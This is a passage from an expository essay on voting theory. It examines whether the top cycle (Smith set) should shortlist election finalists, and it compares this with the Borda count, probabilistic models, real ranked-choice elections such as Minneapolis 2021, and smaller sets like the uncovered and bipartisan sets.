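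The main weakness of this argument is that Bordes's requirement is very strong. In the example of ten candidates, the lower number always wins, except that 10 beats 1. If 1 is a finalist, 10 must be one too, then 9, who beats 10, and so on until all ten are in. The requirement therefore produces no shortlist, though each step may seem reasonable. A weaker requirement is only that a candidate chosen from each of two groups must also be chosen from the two combined. The uncovered set meets this requirement. It excludes a candidate if some rival beats both that candidate and everyone the candidate beats, which leaves only 1, 2 and 10 in the example. Brandt and Dong show that the uncovered set, too, is the smallest list meeting certain consistency conditions. Consistency therefore supports the top cycle only for those who accept Bordes's stronger requirement.

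It is also unclear why a group should meet standards designed for one person. A person who prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, may have made a mistake, but majorities can form such a cycle even when no voter has made a mistake.

### Votes taken in sequence

Parliaments often decide between several versions of a proposal by voting on two at a time. Under the amendment procedure, they take the options in a fixed order, voting on the first against the second, then the winner against the third, and so on to the end of the list. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the US Congress among its users.

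The political scientist Nicholas Miller proved in 1977 that a candidate can win under some order in this procedure exactly when that candidate is in the top cycle. The theorem assumes that there are no ties and that people vote sincerely, meaning that they always vote for whichever of the two options they prefer.

To see that every member x can win, recall that x heads a ranking in which each candidate beats the one directly below. Now hold the votes from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Each new candidate beats the current survivor, and x comes last and wins. In the 15-voter election, this gives each of A, B and C a winning order:

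| Order of voting | Results | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, B, A | C beats D, B beats C, A beats B | A |
| D, A, C, B | A beats D, C beats A, B beats C | B |
| D, B, A, C | B beats D, A beats B, C beats A | C |

A candidate outside the top cycle cannot win, whatever the order of the votes. The first member of the top cycle to come up for a vote either opens the sequence or beats an outsider. From then on, the survivor is always a member, because a member can lose only to another member.

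The theorem supports the top cycle if no order is more justified than any other. The candidates who deserve consideration are then those who could win under some order. In the 15-voter election, whichever of A, B and C comes last among the three wins, wherever D stands. A chairperson who knew the voters' preferences could therefore elect A, B or C by choosing the order, but could never elect D. The first candidate on the list has the hardest task, because that candidate wins only by being the Condorcet winner, as *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) notes. In real voting data, however, Bredereck and colleagues found that changing the order could rarely change the winner.

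Under the successive procedure, an option outside the top cycle can also win if the voting order favours it. The assembly considers the options in order and accepts the first one that a majority ranks above all those still to come. Many European countries use this procedure, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Norway. Suppose an assembly considers the options in Foley and Maskin's example in the order Purple, Red, Blue. Purple fails because only 25% of voters rank it above both of the others. Red then wins because 70% rank it above Blue, even though Purple is the Condorcet winner and therefore the only member of the top cycle. The theorem therefore supports limiting the final to the top cycle only if voting on pairs is a better test than voting on one option against all the rest.

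The assumption of sincere voting also matters, because voters who look ahead may reject an option they like in order to set up a better contest later, and this can change which candidates can win. Evidence on how often they do so is mixed. Bredereck and colleagues cite one study that found such voting in the US Congress and another that found it very rarely succeeded in Norway's parliament.

Some members of the top cycle can win only under a few orders. In the ten-candidate example, candidate 9 beats only candidate 10, so it wins only if 10 comes second to last and 9 comes last, which happens in one order in 90. The theorem shows that candidate 9 could win, but that is a weak reason to put it in the final when other candidates could win under far more orders.

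### Shortlists of two or four

Most elections with a second round fix the number of finalists in advance and choose them by first-choice votes. In the 15-voter election, a top-two runoff therefore admits D, the only candidate outside the top cycle, and eliminates A and C, two of the cycle's three members.

Such losses are less likely when more candidates reach the final. Alaska's general elections have four places, and instant-runoff voting (IRV) picks the winner by repeatedly eliminating the candidate with the fewest first choices. With only four candidates, as in the 15-voter election, everyone reaches the final. But a top-four primary can still eliminate a Condorcet winner from a larger field. Suppose four candidates are each the first choice of 24% of voters, and a fifth is the first choice of the remaining 4% and the second choice of all other voters. The fifth beats each of the others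 76–24 but comes last in the primary.

Foley's *Bracket Voting* proposes a different way to choose among four finalists. The first-place candidate from the primary faces the fourth, the second faces the third, and the two winners meet in a final. Ranked ballots could decide all three contests at once, or voters could vote in the semifinals in September and the final in November. To avoid a third trip to the polls, Foley suggests replacing the primary with petition signatures, or giving the four places to the parties with the most registered voters.

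A Condorcet winner among the four always wins the bracket. If there is none, the winner still belongs to the top cycle of the four, because they have beaten two opponents, one of whom beat the fourth candidate. But the pairings can then decide the result. In the 15-voter election, seeding by first choices sets D against A and B against C. A and B win their semifinals, and A wins the final. Whichever of A, B and C faces D in the semifinals wins the bracket, because the other semifinal eliminates the only candidate who could beat them. When A wins, nine of the 15 voters would have preferred C. Foley accepts such results, arguing that a sports team that wins its semifinal and final need not also beat the loser of the other semifinal.

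With a fixed number of finalists, officials can plan the ballots and dates, broadcasters can plan debates, and voters know how many candidates they will have to study. The top cycle can range from one candidate to the whole field, and its size isn't known until the count is complete. If it has only one member, there is no second campaign. This is efficient if the first ballots reflect settled opinions, but voters who have just ranked ten candidates may know little about some of them. A few weeks of attention to a few candidates could change their minds, even about a Condorcet winner.

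Any first stage that admits a fixed number of finalists has these advantages, even if it doesn't choose them by first choices. Members of the top cycle always have higher Copeland scores than outsiders, so the four candidates with the most head-to-head wins include the whole top cycle if it has at most four members. A first stage could admit these four and keep its timetable. It would need ranked ballots and a rule for equal scores, and it would have to admit some outsiders. For an election with a real second campaign, this seems a better compromise than a primary based on first choices, since it excludes a member of the top cycle only when the cycle has more than four.

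### Borda's objection

The most serious objection to all four arguments is that head-to-head results ignore how far apart voters place the candidates. Consider an election with 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 51 | A, B, C |
| 49 | B, C, A |

A beats both B and C 51–49, so the top cycle is {A} and there is no need for a final. But 49 voters put A last, while every voter puts B first or second. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, has a different winner:

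- A: 2 × 51 = 102 points
- B: 2 × 49 + 1 × 51 = 149 points
- C: 1 × 49 = 49 points

The 51 voters who prefer A to B rank A one place higher, which gives A an advantage of 51 points. The 49 who prefer B rank B two places higher, which gives B an advantage of 98, so B leads by 47 points. Supporters of Borda's method argue that these gaps are evidence of how strongly people feel. In their view, a two-vote majority should not outweigh 49 people who rank A last, when electing B would give the other 51 their second choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among the defenders of electing the Borda winner, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who favour the Condorcet winner.

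Majoritarians reply that a gap in a ranking does not measure strength of feeling. The 49 voters might be almost indifferent between all three candidates, while the 51 might care intensely about electing A over B. Their rankings would be the same either way. B's lead also depends on C, whom every voter ranks below B. Without C, A would win the Borda count by 51 points to 49, so B's supporters could change the winner by nominating someone who has no chance of winning. Borda's defenders can respond that including C reveals that 49 voters prefer even C to A, which is useful information. But this shows only the order of their preferences, and a party can influence how many places lie between A and B through its choice of nominees.

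The Borda count also rewards insincere rankings. Foley and Maskin note that voters can help their favourite by moving its closest rival down, a tactic known as burying. If 48 of A's 51 supporters ranked C above B, B would fall to 101 points and C would rise to 97, so A would win with its unchanged 102. B's supporters cannot change the top cycle here by burying A, because they already rank A last.

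These replies weaken the case for using Borda points to measure intensity, but intensity may still matter. Majority rule gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, and some people will find this unacceptable when a bare majority has little at stake. Ballots on which voters score the candidates could provide more direct evidence of intensity, but voters would have an incentive to exaggerate, and one voter's score of four may not mean the same as another's.

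Anyone who sides with Borda has reason to reject the top cycle even as a first stage. De Donder and colleagues show that all the Borda winners can lie outside the top cycle, and a candidate left out of the final cannot win it. In this election A is the only finalist, so applying the Borda count to the finalists would not help B. If B were admitted and the final were a majority vote, A would still win 51–49 unless at least one voter changed sides. Excluding B therefore matters most when the second stage would take account of the intensity of voters' preferences, or when further campaigning might change a few votes.

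## How many finalists there are, in theory and in real elections

The top cycle is useful as a first stage only if it excludes at least one candidate. If it has just one member, that candidate wins and no final is needed. Mathematical models with many candidates mostly predict that every candidate will be a finalist, while real elections almost always have only one finalist.

### Tournaments decided by coin flips

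In the simplest model, a fair coin flip decides each pairing instead of votes. Three candidates need three flips, which have eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so all three candidates are finalists with probability 1/4. In the other six outcomes, one candidate beats both rivals and is the only finalist.

Larger fields can be worked out from smaller ones. A particular group of *k* candidates out of *n* is the top cycle if it wins all *k*(*n* − *k*) flips against outsiders and its members all reach one another. If *p*(*k*) is the probability that *k* candidates all reach one another, then

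P(top cycle has *k* members) = (number of groups of size *k*) × *p*(*k*) × (1/2)^(*k*(*n* − *k*))

With four candidates, the chance of a single finalist is 4 × 1 × 1/8 = 1/2, and the chance of three finalists is 4 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/8. Two finalists are impossible without ties, so the remaining 3/8 is the chance that all four qualify. The same calculation gives 17/32 for five candidates, and by ten candidates a useful shortlist is very unlikely:

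| Candidates | One finalist | Everyone | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 53.1% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 96.2% | 1.9% |

With ten candidates, almost all the elections in the last column have nine finalists, with only a Condorcet loser excluded. The chance of three to eight finalists is less than one in a thousand.

The chance that everyone qualifies tends to 1 because excluding anybody requires many flips to go the same way. A Condorcet winner has to win *n* − 1 flips and a Condorcet loser has to lose *n* − 1, so the chance of having either is about *n*/2^(*n* − 2). Any other split between finalists and excluded candidates requires at least 2(*n* − 2) flips to go the same way, which is much less likely even though there are many possible splits. The chance of excluding anybody is therefore about 4% with ten candidates and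 less than one in 10,000 with twenty.

Deciding each pairwise contest by a coin flip exaggerates the number of finalists, because real majorities come from voters with consistent rankings. If A beats B and B beats C, A is therefore more likely than not to beat C.

### Voters with random rankings

A more realistic model, called impartial culture, gives each voter a complete ranking chosen independently of the other voters, with every ranking equally likely. Three voters can rank three candidates in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle rises to about 8.8%, roughly a third of the coin-flip figure. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner also rises with the number of candidates. In a very large electorate, it is about 25% with five candidates and 49% with ten.

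These figures describe many voters choosing among a few candidates. In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) proved that the chance that every candidate is a finalist again tends to 1 when the number of voters is fixed and odd and the number of candidates *n* grows without limit. An example would be a panel of three judges ranking thousands of entries.

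They also found how fast the other possibilities disappear. Let the number of voters be 2ℓ − 1, so that ℓ voters are the smallest majority. Up to constant factors that do not depend on *n*, the probabilities are:

| Size of the top cycle | Probability |
|---|---|
| One | *n*^(−(ℓ − 1)/ℓ) |
| A fixed number *s*, at least three | *n*^(−*s*(ℓ − 1)/ℓ) |
| Everyone | 1 minus a term of order *n*^(−(ℓ − 1)/ℓ) |

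Intermediate sizes are even rarer. If the numbers of finalists and excluded candidates both grow with *n*, the probability of a top cycle of that size falls faster than any power of *n*. The probability that the top cycle contains a fixed share of the candidates, such as half, falls exponentially.

An example with three voters and 10,000 candidates shows where these rates come from. A candidate loses to any rival who ranks higher on two of the three ballots. If the candidate is about 100th on every ballot, a given rival ranks higher on two particular ballots with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. There are about 10,000 rivals, so at least one of them probably beats the candidate. A Condorcet winner therefore has to be roughly in the top 100 on all three ballots, and a given candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of that. With 10,000 candidates, the chance that there is a Condorcet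 winner is of the order of 1/100, which is *n*^(−1/2). A top cycle of three requires three such candidates, so its probability is of the order of one in a million.

For three voters, the constant for a Condorcet winner is about 2.8, so the probability of having one in this example is about 2.8%. A Condorcet loser is equally likely, because reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet winner into a Condorcet loser. In almost all of the remaining 94% of cases, all 10,000 candidates are finalists.

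Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as candidates are added, and Robert May proved it in 1971. Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate of decline in 2022. Colin Bell showed in 1981 that, for very large electorates, the top cycle tends to include every candidate. Berchenko and Liu's theorems settle conjectures that Liu, Long and colleagues made in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), where the "candidates" are a language model's possible answers.

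Liu and colleagues also allowed some candidates to be more popular than others. Each candidate has a weight, and each voter draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between fixed limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls at Sauermann's rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Even a clear favourite will eventually lose to somebody if enough rivals enter, because the fixed limits make every new entrant a serious rival. In a real contest with hundreds of entrants, most may have almost no support, and adding more like them would not threaten the favourite.

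### Policies with two or more dimensions

Some decisions have no fixed list of candidates. For example, a council dividing money between parks and roads could propose any pair of amounts. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority wins typically leads from every such policy to every other, so the top cycle contains every possible policy.

The theorem assumes at least three voters, each of whom has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Every point in a space of two or more dimensions must be available, and no point can be a median in every direction. A point is such a median if every line through it (or plane, in three dimensions) has at most half of the voters' ideal points on each side. No other policy can beat such a median, but one rarely exists. If an odd number of voters all have different ideals, a median exists only when one voter's ideal is exactly at the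 centre and the others are balanced on opposite sides of it. Almost any small change of opinion upsets this balance. McKelvey extended the result in 1979 to preferences that do not depend only on distance.

Suppose three voters are choosing how many millions to spend on parks and on roads. Voter 1 wants (2, 2), voter 2 wants (6, 2) and voter 3 wants (2, 5). The table shows how far four policies are from each voter's ideal:

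| Policy | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| (3, 1.1) | 1.35 | 3.13 | 4.03 |
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.27 | 4.98 | 4.00 |
| (5.4, 6.9) | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.89 |

Each policy beats the one above it by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 support the first change, voters 1 and 3 the second, and voters 2 and 3 the third. Yet all three voters prefer the original policy to the final one.

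Each step moves the policy almost to its mirror image across the line joining two voters' ideals. The exact mirror image would be as far from both ideals as the old policy was, so a point just short of it is closer to both. The three lines form a triangle, and each round of three reflections shifts the policy further in a fixed direction. After enough rounds, the policy is so far away that every voter prefers a chosen target policy to it. The target then wins the next vote, so a chain of votes can lead from any policy to any other. If the three ideals lay on a single line, there would be only one line to reflect across, and the policy could not keep moving away. The middle voter's ideal would then beat every other policy.

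McKelvey's theorem is therefore a serious objection to using the top cycle for open-ended bargaining over a budget, although it assumes an unlimited range of policies, which no real budget has. It matters less for elections, where voters compare a few candidates and nobody can propose a new one after each vote.

### Assigning objects to people

The top cycle can also be nearly useless when the number of options is finite. In *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied *n* people dividing *n* houses, one each. There are *n*! possible assignments, or 120 for five people. Each person ranks the houses and compares assignments only by the house they would receive, so they are indifferent between assignments that give them the same one. This makes ties common, and a tie counts as a link in a chain.

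For five or more people, they proved that the top cycle can have only five sizes:

| Assignments in the top cycle | When this happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone has a different first choice |
| 2 | Two people share their first and second choices, and the others have different first choices from among the remaining houses |
| All but 2 | Two people share their last and second-to-last choices, and the others have different last choices from among the remaining houses |
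| All but 1 | Everyone has a different last choice |
| All | Any other case |

If an election fits one of the first two rows and also a later one, the earlier row applies. The first two rows cover the easy cases, with little conflict over the best houses. If all rankings are equally likely, five people have a 3.8% chance of all wanting different houses and a 2.4% chance of fitting the second row. In the other 94% of cases, the top cycle excludes at most two of the 120 assignments.

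Bad assignments can remain in the top cycle because a majority can gain while others lose a great deal. In an example with seven people, the top cycle includes an assignment that gives many of them their last choice. To prove the theorem, Brandt and colleagues had a computer check every possible set of preferences for five people, about nine million after removing equivalent cases. They then extended the result to larger groups by changing the houses of five people at a time.

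Smaller groups allow a few other sizes. With four people, for example, the top cycle can also contain all but three of the 24 assignments. In elections between ordinary candidates, by contrast, McGarvey's theorem implies that the top cycle can have any size, except that it can't have exactly two members when there are no ties.

### Records of real elections

Real ballots give a very different picture. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in three large collections of ranked ballots:

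| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 |
| Two Australian states, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

The American collection includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the rest are for public office. Most of the Scottish elections fill several seats at once. Of the 1,936 elections in total, 16 (0.8%) have no Condorcet winner. In the others, the top cycle has one member, so a final would be unnecessary.

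A candidate with more than half of the first choices is automatically the Condorcet winner, so some of these elections were never likely to produce a cycle. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) therefore includes only elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. Of these 182 elections, just one had no Condorcet winner. Surveys of voters give similar results. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* examines 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and finds no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them.

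The cycles that Todd and Volić describe in detail each have three members. One comes from a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. These three were the only candidates, so a first stage using the top cycle would have excluded nobody. In the 2022 election in the Scottish ward of West Garioch, the top cycle contained three of the eight candidates, and those three won the ward's three seats.

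Condorcet winners are less common in small, informal votes. Of 22,309 polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked ballots, 73.6% had one. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, analysed its non-political polls in 2024 and found a Condorcet winner in 83% of those with at least ten votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's article *Condorcet winner criterion*.

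Ties are part of the reason some elections have no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studied a mixed collection that includes sports results as well as votes. In that collection, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, and in another 8% some candidate lost to nobody but tied with at least one rival. Among rankings of cities, the figures were 37% and 28%. A small group choosing among many options therefore has much more reason than a city electorate to plan for several finalists.

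### The Minneapolis cycle of 2021

The one exception among Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections was the contest for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council in November 2021. There were five candidates. Cam Gordon, the incumbent, was a Green, Yusra Arab belonged to the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, and Robin Worlobah was a democratic socialist. Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin each lost to all three of them by at least 2,000 votes. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give these results for the leading three:

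| Pairing | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Arab beats Gordon | 4,324–4,098 | 226 |
| Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 19 |

The top cycle consisted of Arab, Gordon and Worlobah. The city used instant-runoff voting, which eliminated Gordon in third place and elected Worlobah, although more voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah than the reverse. McCune and McCune knew of no earlier American political election with a documented cycle.

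The cycle would have disappeared if ten voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had ranked them the other way round. Arab would then have won that comparison by one vote and become the Condorcet winner, and the city would have had one finalist instead of three. With margins this small, a recount or a few late ballots could change the list of finalists, so officials would have to settle any disputes about the count before a final campaign could begin.

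### Why real elections have fewer cycles

Many voters in real elections judge candidates by similar standards, so their rankings are not random. The most familiar standard is a scale from left to right. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majorities cannot form a cycle if all candidates and voters have positions on one line and each voter, comparing two candidates on the same side of them, prefers the closer one. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago reports that preferences in partisan elections largely follow a left-right scale.

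The reason is that nobody on such a scale ranks the middle one of three candidates last. Suppose B is in the middle, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Everyone who prefers A to B must rank C last, since B cannot be last. These voters are a majority and all prefer A to C, so C cannot beat A. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction.

The ballots from Alaska's special election of August 2022 come close to this pattern. Graham-Squire and McCune tabulate 132,339 ballots that put Begich, Palin and Peltola in a definite order, and only 6% place Begich, the Condorcet winner, last. In Minneapolis, 6,029 ballots put the three leading candidates in a definite order. Worlobah was last on 28% of these, Gordon on 31% and Arab on 41%, so none was a natural middle candidate. All three belonged to the left or centre-left, and voters' choices among them may have had little to do with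 the divide between Democrats and Republicans.

Elections also have fewer serious candidates than names on the ballot. Five people ran in Minneapolis, but the two weakest had no chance of joining the top cycle. Under impartial culture, going from five equally strong candidates to three cuts the chance of a cycle at the top from about 25% to 9%.

The size of the electorate also matters. Impartial culture assumes a population that is evenly split on every pair of candidates, so chance decides each comparison however many people vote. If the population leans even slightly towards one candidate in each pair, the majorities in a large enough electorate will almost certainly match those leanings. A cycle then appears only if the population's majorities are cyclic or some comparisons are extremely close. Myers's figures fit this explanation, though polls with more voters may also differ in their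 subjects and number of options.

Incomplete ballots can hide cycles. If every voter ranked only one candidate, the candidate with more first choices would win each head-to-head comparison. The first-choice totals would put the candidates in order, so no cycle could appear, whatever the voters thought of the others. Some cities limit how many candidates a voter may rank, and this prevented complete rankings in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections. Voters who insincerely bury a rival can also create a cycle that the electorate's true preferences do not contain.

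Missing rankings can also produce a cycle. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and 1,572 ballots in Ward 2 ranked Arab but neither Gordon nor Worlobah. Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 votes. If all 1,572 voters had ranked one above the other and at least 823 of them (52.4%) had preferred Worlobah, she would have beaten both rivals and been the only finalist.

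## Weak finalists and the sets proposed instead

Cycles are rare in real elections, but when a cycle has four or more members, the top cycle can include a candidate whom every voter ranks below another finalist. Brandt and Lederer call this its main disadvantage. Theorists have proposed several smaller sets that exclude such candidates.

### Pareto-dominated finalists

Three voters rank four candidates:

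| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Y, Z, W, X |
| 2 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 3 | X, Y, Z, W |

All three voters prefer Z to W, so W is Pareto-dominated. But W is still a finalist, because W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, each by 2–1, which gives W a chain of majority wins to every other candidate. In the other two pairings, Y beats W and Z beats X, also by 2–1.

A different pair of voters supports each step of W's chain, and no step compares W with Z. One narrow win is enough to start a chain, however badly the candidate does against the others. Under the amendment procedure, a chairperson could get W elected by putting the candidates to a vote in the order Z, Y, X, W. If everyone votes sincerely, Y beats Z, X beats Y and W beats X, although every voter prefers Z to W.

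Without ties, a Pareto-dominated candidate can be a finalist only if the top cycle has at least four members. If everyone prefers Z to W, every voter who prefers W to a third candidate also prefers Z to that candidate. Z therefore beats every candidate W beats, so any chain of pairwise wins leading from W to Z must have at least three wins and include at least four candidates. The three-way cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland were too small to contain a dominated candidate.

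Brandt and Lederer consider the drawback tolerable because it occurs only with both a cycle and a unanimous preference, and unanimity is unlikely with many voters. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, the chance that all prefer a particular one is 1/8 with three voters and less than one in a million with 20.

The rarity of exact unanimity is a weaker defence than it seems, because near-unanimity causes almost the same problem. Suppose 333 voters hold each of the three rankings and one more voter ranks the candidates W, X, Y, Z. Each pairwise majority still favours the same candidate, so W is still a finalist, although 999 of the 1,000 voters prefer Z to W. The extra voter means W is no longer Pareto-dominated, but this hardly makes W a better candidate. The rarity of cycles with four or more members is a better defence, and it applies to electorates of any size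 that resemble those in the public records.

It does not apply to small panels with many options. If three judges rank 10,000 entries at random, all 10,000 are usually finalists, but on average all but about 49 are Pareto-dominated. Assigning houses to people causes a similar problem. An assignment is wasteful if two people each prefer the other's house, since they could swap without affecting anyone else. Brandt and colleagues point out that such assignments exist unless everyone ranks the houses identically. The top cycle often includes them, though they are dominated only in a weaker sense, because the other people are indifferent to the swap.

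### Removing dominated candidates first

Another reply is to remove every Pareto-dominated candidate and then find the top cycle of the rest. In the example, this removes W and leaves a cycle of X, Y and Z. Brandt and Lederer trace the procedure to a 1979 paper by Bordes. They note that it keeps the top cycle's resistance to insincere voting, which is lost if dominated candidates are removed after finding the top cycle instead.

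The procedure needs more information than the margins. Suppose two voters with exactly opposite rankings join the three in the example. Their votes cancel out in every pairing, so no margin changes. But one of them prefers W to Z, so W is no longer dominated. Officials who have the ballots can easily check for unanimity, so this matters mainly when they publish only the margins. The larger limitation is that one dissenting voter is enough to keep a weak candidate in the final, as in the election with 1,000 voters.

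### The uncovered set

The uncovered set also excludes W in that larger election. Z covers W, meaning Z beats both W and everyone W beats (here only X). Nobody covers X, Y or Z, so these three form the uncovered set.

The members of the uncovered set are also the candidates who reach every other candidate in at most two steps. If a candidate loses to a rival who does not cover them, they must beat somebody who beats that rival. W is outside the uncovered set because its shortest chain to Z has three steps.

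Peter Fishburn (1977) and Nicholas Miller (1980) independently proposed the uncovered set. In *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006), Miller noted that the literature has since used at least three slightly different definitions of covering. They differ only when some majorities are tied.

A Pareto-dominated candidate is never in the uncovered set, because a candidate whom every voter prefers to them also covers them. The handbook chapter by Brandt and colleagues reports a converse, which Brandt and Geist proved in 2014. Any rule that uses only the majority tournament and never selects a Pareto-dominated candidate must choose from the uncovered set, because for every covered candidate, some set of ballots produces the same tournament and makes that candidate Pareto-dominated. The uncovered set is therefore the largest shortlist such a rule can produce.

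The uncovered set can be much smaller than the top cycle. For five people and five houses, Brandt and colleagues found that most sets of preferences leave only two uncovered assignments out of 120. But when coin flips decide the pairings, the uncovered set, like the top cycle, rarely narrows a large field. With 50 candidates, the chance that it excludes anybody is less than 0.2%, because each candidate almost certainly beats every other either directly or by beating someone who does.

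Unlike the top cycle, the uncovered set can also change when a candidate it excludes withdraws. Suppose another electorate produces the same six results among W, X, Y and Z, but without the unanimous preference for Z over W. A fifth candidate, V, then enters, beats Z and loses to the other three. Y covers V, so V is excluded. W now reaches Z in two steps, by beating V, who beats Z, so W joins the uncovered set. If V withdraws, W is excluded again.

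A related set, the minimal covering set, avoids the problem. It is the smallest group for which every outsider, if added to the group by itself, would be covered by a member. In the five-candidate example, it is {X, Y, Z} whether or not V runs. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (Brandt, 2008) showed that the top cycle can be defined similarly, as the smallest group for which every outsider, if added by itself, would be a Condorcet loser.

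### The Banks set

A candidate is in the Banks set if they beat everyone else in a group whose results contain no cycle and to which nobody can be added without creating one. The example has three such groups: {Y, Z, W}, headed by Y; {Z, W, X}, headed by Z; and {X, Y}, headed by X. W heads {W, X}, but is not in the Banks set because Z beats both W and X and so can join the group without creating a cycle.

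The set comes from a 1985 analysis of the amendment procedure by the political scientist Jeffrey Banks. If voters look ahead, the candidates who can win under some order are exactly the members of the Banks set. Take the order Z, Y, X, W, under which sincere voters elect W. Voters who look ahead know that X would lose to W in the last vote, so a vote for X is effectively a vote for W. Since majorities prefer both Y and Z to W, X loses the second vote to whichever of them it faces. The first vote therefore decides between Y and Z, and Y wins. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* describes this as a limit on the power of whoever sets the order.

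The Banks set always lies inside the uncovered set and is sometimes smaller. In the handbook chapter's example with seven candidates, the Banks set has three members and the uncovered set has four. The Banks set has the same weakness in the example with V, where W belongs to it until V withdraws. Brandt proved that, for both sets, finalists can be removed but never added when excluded candidates withdraw.

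Finding the whole Banks set is hard because the number of groups to check can grow exponentially. Deciding whether a given candidate belongs to it is NP-complete, even with only five voters, so probably no method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. One member is easy to find by going through the candidates in any order and keeping each one who beats everybody kept so far. The last candidate kept is a member. This is enough to pick a winner, but a shortlist needs all the members. With a handful of candidates, a computer can check every group.

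### The Copeland winners

The Copeland winners are the candidates with the highest Copeland score. In the example they are Y and Z, with two wins each, so this shortlist excludes X as well as W. The scores are easy to compute and explain. No candidate covers a Copeland winner, because one who did would have a higher score.

The drawback is that weak candidates can decide who reaches the final. Without W, candidates X, Y and Z each have one win, so all three are Copeland winners. When W enters, Y and Z each gain a win and X gains a loss, so X is no longer a Copeland winner. W has the same results as Z against X and Y but loses to Z. Z's party could therefore keep X out of the final by nominating a second candidate whom every voter considers worse than Z.

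Withdrawals can also shorten the list. If X and W withdraw, Y is the only Copeland winner because Y beats Z. This makes the Copeland score a poor basis for a shortlist when excluded candidates might challenge the result or leave the race.

### The bipartisan set

The bipartisan set comes from a game between two parties. Each party names a candidate without knowing the other's choice, and the party whose candidate wins the head-to-head comparison wins the game. In a cycle, any predictable choice can be beaten, so each party should choose at random. When no head-to-head comparison is tied, there is exactly one lottery over the candidates in which no candidate is more likely to beat the drawn candidate than to lose to that candidate. The bipartisan set contains every candidate with a positive chance of being drawn in this lottery.

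In the example, the lottery gives X, Y and Z a chance of one third each. Against a candidate drawn this way, each of the three is equally likely to win, lose or face itself. W beats only X and loses to Y and Z, so naming W is a bad choice. The bipartisan set is {X, Y, Z}, and it stays the same when V enters because V beats only one of the three.

According to the handbook chapter, the probabilities do not measure the candidates' strength. If a rule selected only the candidates with the highest probability, a candidate could lose a place by getting better results.

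De Donder and colleagues note that the bipartisan set lies inside the minimal covering set, which lies inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the top cycle. The table compares the main sets, where *n* is the number of candidates:

| Set | Members in the example | If excluded candidates withdraw | Finding all the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | W, X, Y, Z | No change | Time proportional to *n*² |
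| Uncovered set | X, Y, Z | May shrink | Fast, about *n*^2.38 with the best methods |
| Banks set | X, Y, Z | May shrink | No fast method known |
| Bipartisan set | X, Y, Z | No change | Fast, by linear programming |
| Copeland winners | Y, Z | May shrink or grow | Time proportional to *n*² |

If there are no ties, all five sets are the same when the top cycle has one or three members, so the choice between them matters only when the cycle has four or more. In the 15-voter election, each set is {A, B, C}.

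### How narrow a stable rule can be

A rule is stable if removing excluded candidates never changes its list of finalists, and if two fields of candidates that produce the same list also produce it when combined. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are all stable. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues proved in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) that no stable rule based on majority tournaments produces shorter lists on average than the bipartisan set.

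The proof takes any tournament and reverses all the results of one candidate, *c*. A stable rule must select *c* in at least one of the two tournaments. Suppose it excluded *c* from both. Make two copies of all the other candidates, one on the left and one on the right, keeping the original results within each copy. Call a candidate strong if they beat *c* in the original tournament and weak if they lost to *c*. Then set the results between the copies as follows:

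- The strong candidates on the left beat the weak ones on the right and lose to the strong ones on the right.
- The weak candidates on the left beat the strong ones on the right and lose to the weak ones on the right.

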